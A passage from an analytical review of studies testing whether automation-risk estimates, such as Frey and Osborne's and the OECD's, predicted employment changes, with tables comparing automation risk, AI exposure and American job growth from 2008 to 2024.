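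The study also has no data on which occupations firms automated. An occupation could grow because firms didn't automate it or because they did and sold more, and the employment figures would look the same. Automation can also change the work in an occupation without changing the number of workers. Handel cites research by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who found that lawyers spent only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the one task that software could readily take over. If software did take it over, lawyers might spend more time on other work. Counting workers misses such changes, but it is still the right way to test the fear that jobs would disappear.

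Broad occupational groups also hide opposite trends. Information and communications technology professionals, the study's fastest-growing group, include both programmers and software engineers. In the United States, the number of programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, while that of software engineers working on applications rose by 83%. Some of this may reflect changing job titles. Broad groups do contain enough survey respondents to keep random error down. Mixing safe and risky jobs should also make a real difference between the halves look smaller rather than create a false one.

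### Is the risk score better than older measures?

Coelli and Borland used much finer occupational categories. They compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities for 701 American occupations with employment growth from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Then they asked whether the probabilities added anything to a simpler classification that economists already used, which sorts jobs as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive.

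| Used to explain growth | Growth at probability 1 compared with probability 0 | Chance of so large a difference if there were no link | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford probability alone | 6.6 points lower | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Routine-work categories alone | – | – | 8.2% |
| Both together | 2.7 points lower | 34.5% | 8.4% |

On their own, the Oxford probabilities predicted slower employment growth, but they added almost nothing once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation was routine. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, mostly office and sales work, grew by only about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% in the other categories. The Oxford probabilities reflected much of this pattern, since 81% of routine cognitive employment was in their high-risk band. But they could be badly wrong where they departed from it. Personal care aides were also in the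 high-risk band, and their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Coelli and Borland trace the weakness to the expert labels. For example, the Oxford group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the listed tasks for these jobs include interviewing staff and advising managers. The group also assumed that enough data would be available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

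Automation may still have had an effect. The routine-work classification already assumes that computers take over routine tasks. The test counts against Frey and Osborne's claim to have improved on that classification. The same doubt applies to the OECD's estimates, which are derived from the same labels. The OECD does not report in its brief whether its estimates predict growth better than the routine-work categories do.

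The OECD's risk estimates may predict better than Frey and Osborne's because they use workers' own accounts of their tasks, but an Australian test gives only limited support for this. Cebulla (2024), in *The time-less threat of automation*, compared five indicators with census employment in 2011, 2016 and 2021, sector by sector. The OECD's high-risk share was related to employment change in finance and insurance but not in manufacturing, retail and wholesale, public services, or IT and professional services. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were not related to employment change in any of these sectors. However, the test put the OECD's measure at a disadvantage, because Cebulla had its scores only for broad occupational groups and had to give every detailed occupation within a group the same score.

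### Did the predictions simply fail?

Some critics reject the predictions altogether. *Oops* (2022), an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, points out that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. By the end of 2021, employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest Oxford probabilities of automation, and fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who had the lowest.

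This argument treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost, which Frey and Osborne had said it was not. Two occupations from opposite ends of a list of hundreds also cannot show whether the list is in a sensible order. Across all the occupations, ITIF itself found a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss, which is weak but in the predicted direction. The OECD's study, which used different estimates and mostly European data, also found a difference in the predicted direction, with employment growing by 6% in the higher-risk half of occupations and 18% in the lower-risk half. If risk estimates of this kind were worthless, the two halves should have grown at about the same rate. However, the difference does not confirm the 47% or any other estimate of how many jobs are at risk.

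ITIF's better argument is about productivity. If machines had been replacing people quickly, output per hour should have risen quickly too, but in the United States it had grown slowly since 2013. This is evidence against rapid automation, and it also makes automation a less obvious explanation for slow job growth in the riskier occupations.

Handel tested the popular examples more systematically. He collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable, from truck drivers to journalists, and found that their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all American employment.

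He then separated the occupations that earlier computers had probably affected from those that only robots and AI were likely to threaten. The first group grew by 2.7% and the second by 13.9%. Telemarketing jobs had already fallen by 37% and programming jobs by 30% between 1999 and 2009, before the recent advances in AI. The examples came from other people's books, so they are not a fair sample of all high-risk work. But they suggest that older technology and other long-running trends often explain weak employment in the 2010s better than AI does.

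### Automation risk and AI exposure

Georgieff and Hyee studied occupations' exposure to AI over the same years as the 2021 study and found no clear relationship with employment growth. Cebulla misreads this result when writing that the 2021 finding of slower growth in high-risk occupations was "later revised". AI exposure is a different property from automation risk, and Georgieff and Hyee did not recalculate the link between automation risk and growth.

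Their measure starts from the progress that AI made between 2010 and 2015 in nine applications, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games. Online workers judged which human abilities each application could be used for, and Georgieff and Hyee used the Survey of Adult Skills to estimate how heavily each occupation relied on those abilities. The result nearly reverses the pattern of automation risk:

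| Workers' education, 2012 | Share in the half with higher automation risk | Share in the half with higher AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 16% |
| Middle | 53% | 37% |
| High | 13% | 82% |

Kitchen assistants and cleaners have a high automation risk and low AI exposure, while managers have a low automation risk and high AI exposure. Employment growth can therefore be slower in occupations with a higher automation risk without being clearly linked to AI exposure.

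Georgieff and Hyee at first found faster growth in more exposed occupations, as one would expect from the table. The link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for exposure to trade, software or robots. It is therefore unclear whether the earlier study's gap between 6% and 18% would remain after the same adjustments. In its brief, the OECD describes controls for the comparison between countries but none for the comparison between occupations.

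A positive link did hold up in the third of cases where computer use was highest. There, employment growth was 5.7 percentage points higher when AI exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). The link remained when Georgieff and Hyee compared only occupations within the same broad group, so it did not just reflect differences between groups such as managers and clerks. They suggest that people with good digital skills could use AI to become more productive and move on to more valuable tasks. But the link did not appear in every country, and it was not statistically significant with one of two alternative measures of exposure.

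AI was probably also still rare at work when the study's data ended. In the United States, only 0.24% of job advertisements asked for technical AI skills in 2019, although many people can use AI without such skills.

The OECD's view of what machines can do has changed since then. In a 2022 update that Cebulla cites, Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini concluded that AI could now automate some higher-level cognitive skills as well as routine tasks. They did not expect whole jobs to disappear, because most jobs combine these skills with others that still can't be automated.

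### American employment from 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the older and newer measures in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. For AI, they used a score that other researchers had built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. The score reflects how much of an occupation's work people brought to the chatbot and how successfully the chatbot helped. Broady and colleagues took the occupations with the highest and lowest scores and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

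| American occupations | Change in employment, 2019–2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | −3% | Average of 36 occupations |
| Moderate automation risk | −6% | Average of 18 occupations |
| Low automation risk | +8% | Average of 16 occupations |
| Highest AI scores | +4% | Total employment |
| Lowest AI scores | −1% | Total employment |

The 2013 probabilities still separated the low-risk occupations from the rest, but they did not correctly rank the moderate-risk and high-risk groups. This is largely because of fashion models, whose employment rose by 131% and who count as much as customer service representatives in a simple average. Without them, the average employment change in the high-risk group would be about −6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group. The comparison also spans the pandemic, and occupations chosen from the two ends of the AI scale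 are not a representative sample.

The growth among occupations with the highest AI scores fits what Georgieff and Hyee found for computer-intensive work, but some of these occupations went from growth to decline. Employment of interpreters and translators, who had the highest score of the 70 occupations, grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018 in Handel's figures but fell by 9% in the newer ones. Employment of customer service representatives grew by 32% and then fell by 7%. Handel's figures include the self-employed and the newer ones do not, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Total employment in the high-scoring occupations fell by about 0.5% in the final year, from 8.66 million to 8.62 million.

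The automation-risk ranking is a poor guide to such changes because AI has made some of its assumptions outdated. Frey and Osborne treated originality and social intelligence as barriers to automation and gave writers and authors a less than 4% probability of being automated, but writers now have one of the highest AI scores. Broady and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models answered 82% of questions on emotional intelligence tests correctly, compared with 56% for people. In 2026, Spotify announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code and mainly reviewed what AI had written.

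The employment figures stop in 2024, before that change. For 2026, Broady and colleagues can cite only layoff announcements. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports that American employers announced about 301,000 job cuts from January to April. Technology companies were spending more on AI then, but some cut jobs to pay for it rather than because AI had taken over the work.
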